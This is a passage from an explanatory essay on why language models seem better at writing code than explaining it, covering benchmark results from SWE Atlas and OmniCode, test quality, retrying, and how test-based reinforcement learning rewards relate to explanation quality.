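However, SWE Atlas differs from the GitHub conversations in two ways. Its agents can open the files, and its rubrics hold code to a standard similar to the one for explanations. Either difference could explain why the gap is small in SWE Atlas, so missing context and scoring rules both remain possible causes of the gap in the GitHub conversations.

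Missing context also harms code. Tufano and colleagues describe a user of Zotify, a music downloader, who posted fixes from ChatGPT for two errors. A maintainer advised against them because one fix would leave some songs with temporary file names, and those names caused the other error. The researchers suspect ChatGPT had seen too little of the program, though they didn't have the prompt.

If context were the main factor, bug fixing should generally go worse than writing new code, because a fix depends on the surrounding program. Tufano and colleagues found this pattern, with about 50% success for fixing bugs and 80% for features. But Ehsani and colleagues found that bug fixing did slightly better than code generation. Developers may have supplied an error message that contained most of what ChatGPT needed.

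A fairer test would use the same functions for both tasks. Some models would write a function and others would explain it, with or without access to the rest of the project. If *G* is the score for generation, *E* is the score for explanation, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for with and without the project, the quantity of interest is

(*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*G*₁ − *G*₀).

A positive result would mean that context helps with explaining code more than with writing it. If *E*₁ were still well below *G*₁, something other than missing context, such as the scoring or the models themselves, would have to explain the remaining gap.

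### Running code and trying again

When generated code crashes, the developer can paste the error back into the chat or fix a small mistake by hand, and the conversation may still count as helpful. A false explanation produces no error message, and Kabir and colleagues found that readers often miss mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

The low scores for writing tests support this explanation. A test is code that an agent can run, but a successful run doesn't show that the test is good. In OmniCode, a test must pass with the correct fix and fail with several plausible but wrong ones. The agent never sees those wrong fixes, so it can't use them to find gaps in its test.

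SWE Atlas checks tests in a similar way, by removing the code they are supposed to test. Raghavendra and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to test a function that processes email in paperless-ngx, a document management program. GPT-5.4 tested it with messages that had already been read and checked that nothing changed and that the function returned 0. The test passed, but it also passed when the benchmark replaced the function with one that does nothing and returns 0.

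A better test would use unread messages and check that the function marks them as read. GPT-5.4 could not learn this by running its own test, because the original function worked. An unused import in a refactoring task also causes no crash. In both cases, running the code doesn't show the agent what is wrong.

Running a program can also improve an explanation, since agents answered fewer SWE Atlas questions completely when they couldn't run commands. The useful distinction is therefore whether running the program would expose a mistake.

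Retrying could help on many tasks if there were a reliable way to recognize a good answer. Across the three parts of SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43.5% of its attempts but solved only 29.2% of the tasks in all three attempts, so it gave both good and bad answers to some tasks. A test suite can often pick out the good answers when the task is to write new code, but to check an explanation, the developer may have to read the code they hoped to avoid reading.

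In the GitHub conversations, developers complained about explanations almost three times as often as about generated code. This doesn't fit well with the idea that mistakes in prose are harder to notice, since developers should then have reported fewer of them. One possible reason is that half of the complaints were about omissions. Readers can easily tell that an explanation is too vague to use, even if they don't know whether it is true.

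### Training with tests as the reward

Companies that develop models often train them further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. For code, a test suite can supply the reward. One common version works like this:

1. The model receives a programming task, such as writing `merge_ranges`, and generates several answers.
2. A program runs each answer against the tests and gives it a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.
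3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.
5. It repeats this with many other tasks.

For *n* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the comparison in the third step is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each passing answer and −0.25 for each failing one. The adjustment increases the sum of *A*ᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *c*), where P(*y*ᵢ | *c*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y*ᵢ in context *c*. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

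The tests don't check what the model writes about its code. If two answers contain the same correct function but one describes it falsely, both get a reward of 1. This kind of training doesn't directly reward truthful explanations of code. It could also teach the model to change code habitually, which would fit the edit bias that Yang and colleagues found in some answers to questions about codebases.

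On the other hand, a model can hardly fix a large program without working out what it does. Training that rewards successful fixes may therefore improve the model's understanding and, as a result, its explanations. The training method alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested versions of Claude Opus from 4.1, released in August 2025, to 4.7, released in April 2026, on 30 tasks from each of the three parts of SWE Atlas. Scores rose with every version in all three parts. According to Siegel, they rose from about 17% to 49% for codebase questions and from under 20% to about 45% for refactoring. The team worries that a narrow focus on fixing bugs and adding features could produce "excellent 'patchers'" that are poor engineers, but these results don't show explanation falling behind.

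On the full leaderboards, gains on questions exceed gains on coding tasks by even more. Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by 27 points for questions, 17 for refactoring and 12 for writing tests. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the same scores rose by 24, 11 and 13 points. If training mainly improved code at the expense of explanation, we would expect scores for questions to rise less than the other two.

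This evidence is only indirect, because companies also change the training data, model size and agent software between versions, and they may reward models for good explanations as well as for passing tests. Scores on questions may also have improved faster because newer agents run the software more often, which earns points under the SWE Atlas rubrics.

To check directly whether rewards from tests affect how well a model explains code, researchers could train one copy of a model with those rewards and give another copy the same amount of training without them. Both copies would explain unfamiliar code before and after training, and graders would mark the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The marks would show whether the explanations had improved, and comparing the two copies would show whether the test rewards were responsible.

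Rewards for passing tests are also an unlikely cause of the original gap, because the GitHub conversations date from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT's training at that time emphasize rewards based on human preferences. Heavy use of automatically checked rewards for code came later, with models that reason before they answer.

Reinforcement learning can reward explanations too, because it only needs a score. Lyu and colleagues used a model judge to supply the score when they trained Qwen3-8B. A judge that can't distinguish a true explanation from a plausible but false one would reward both, so this training also depends on a reliable way to check prose.
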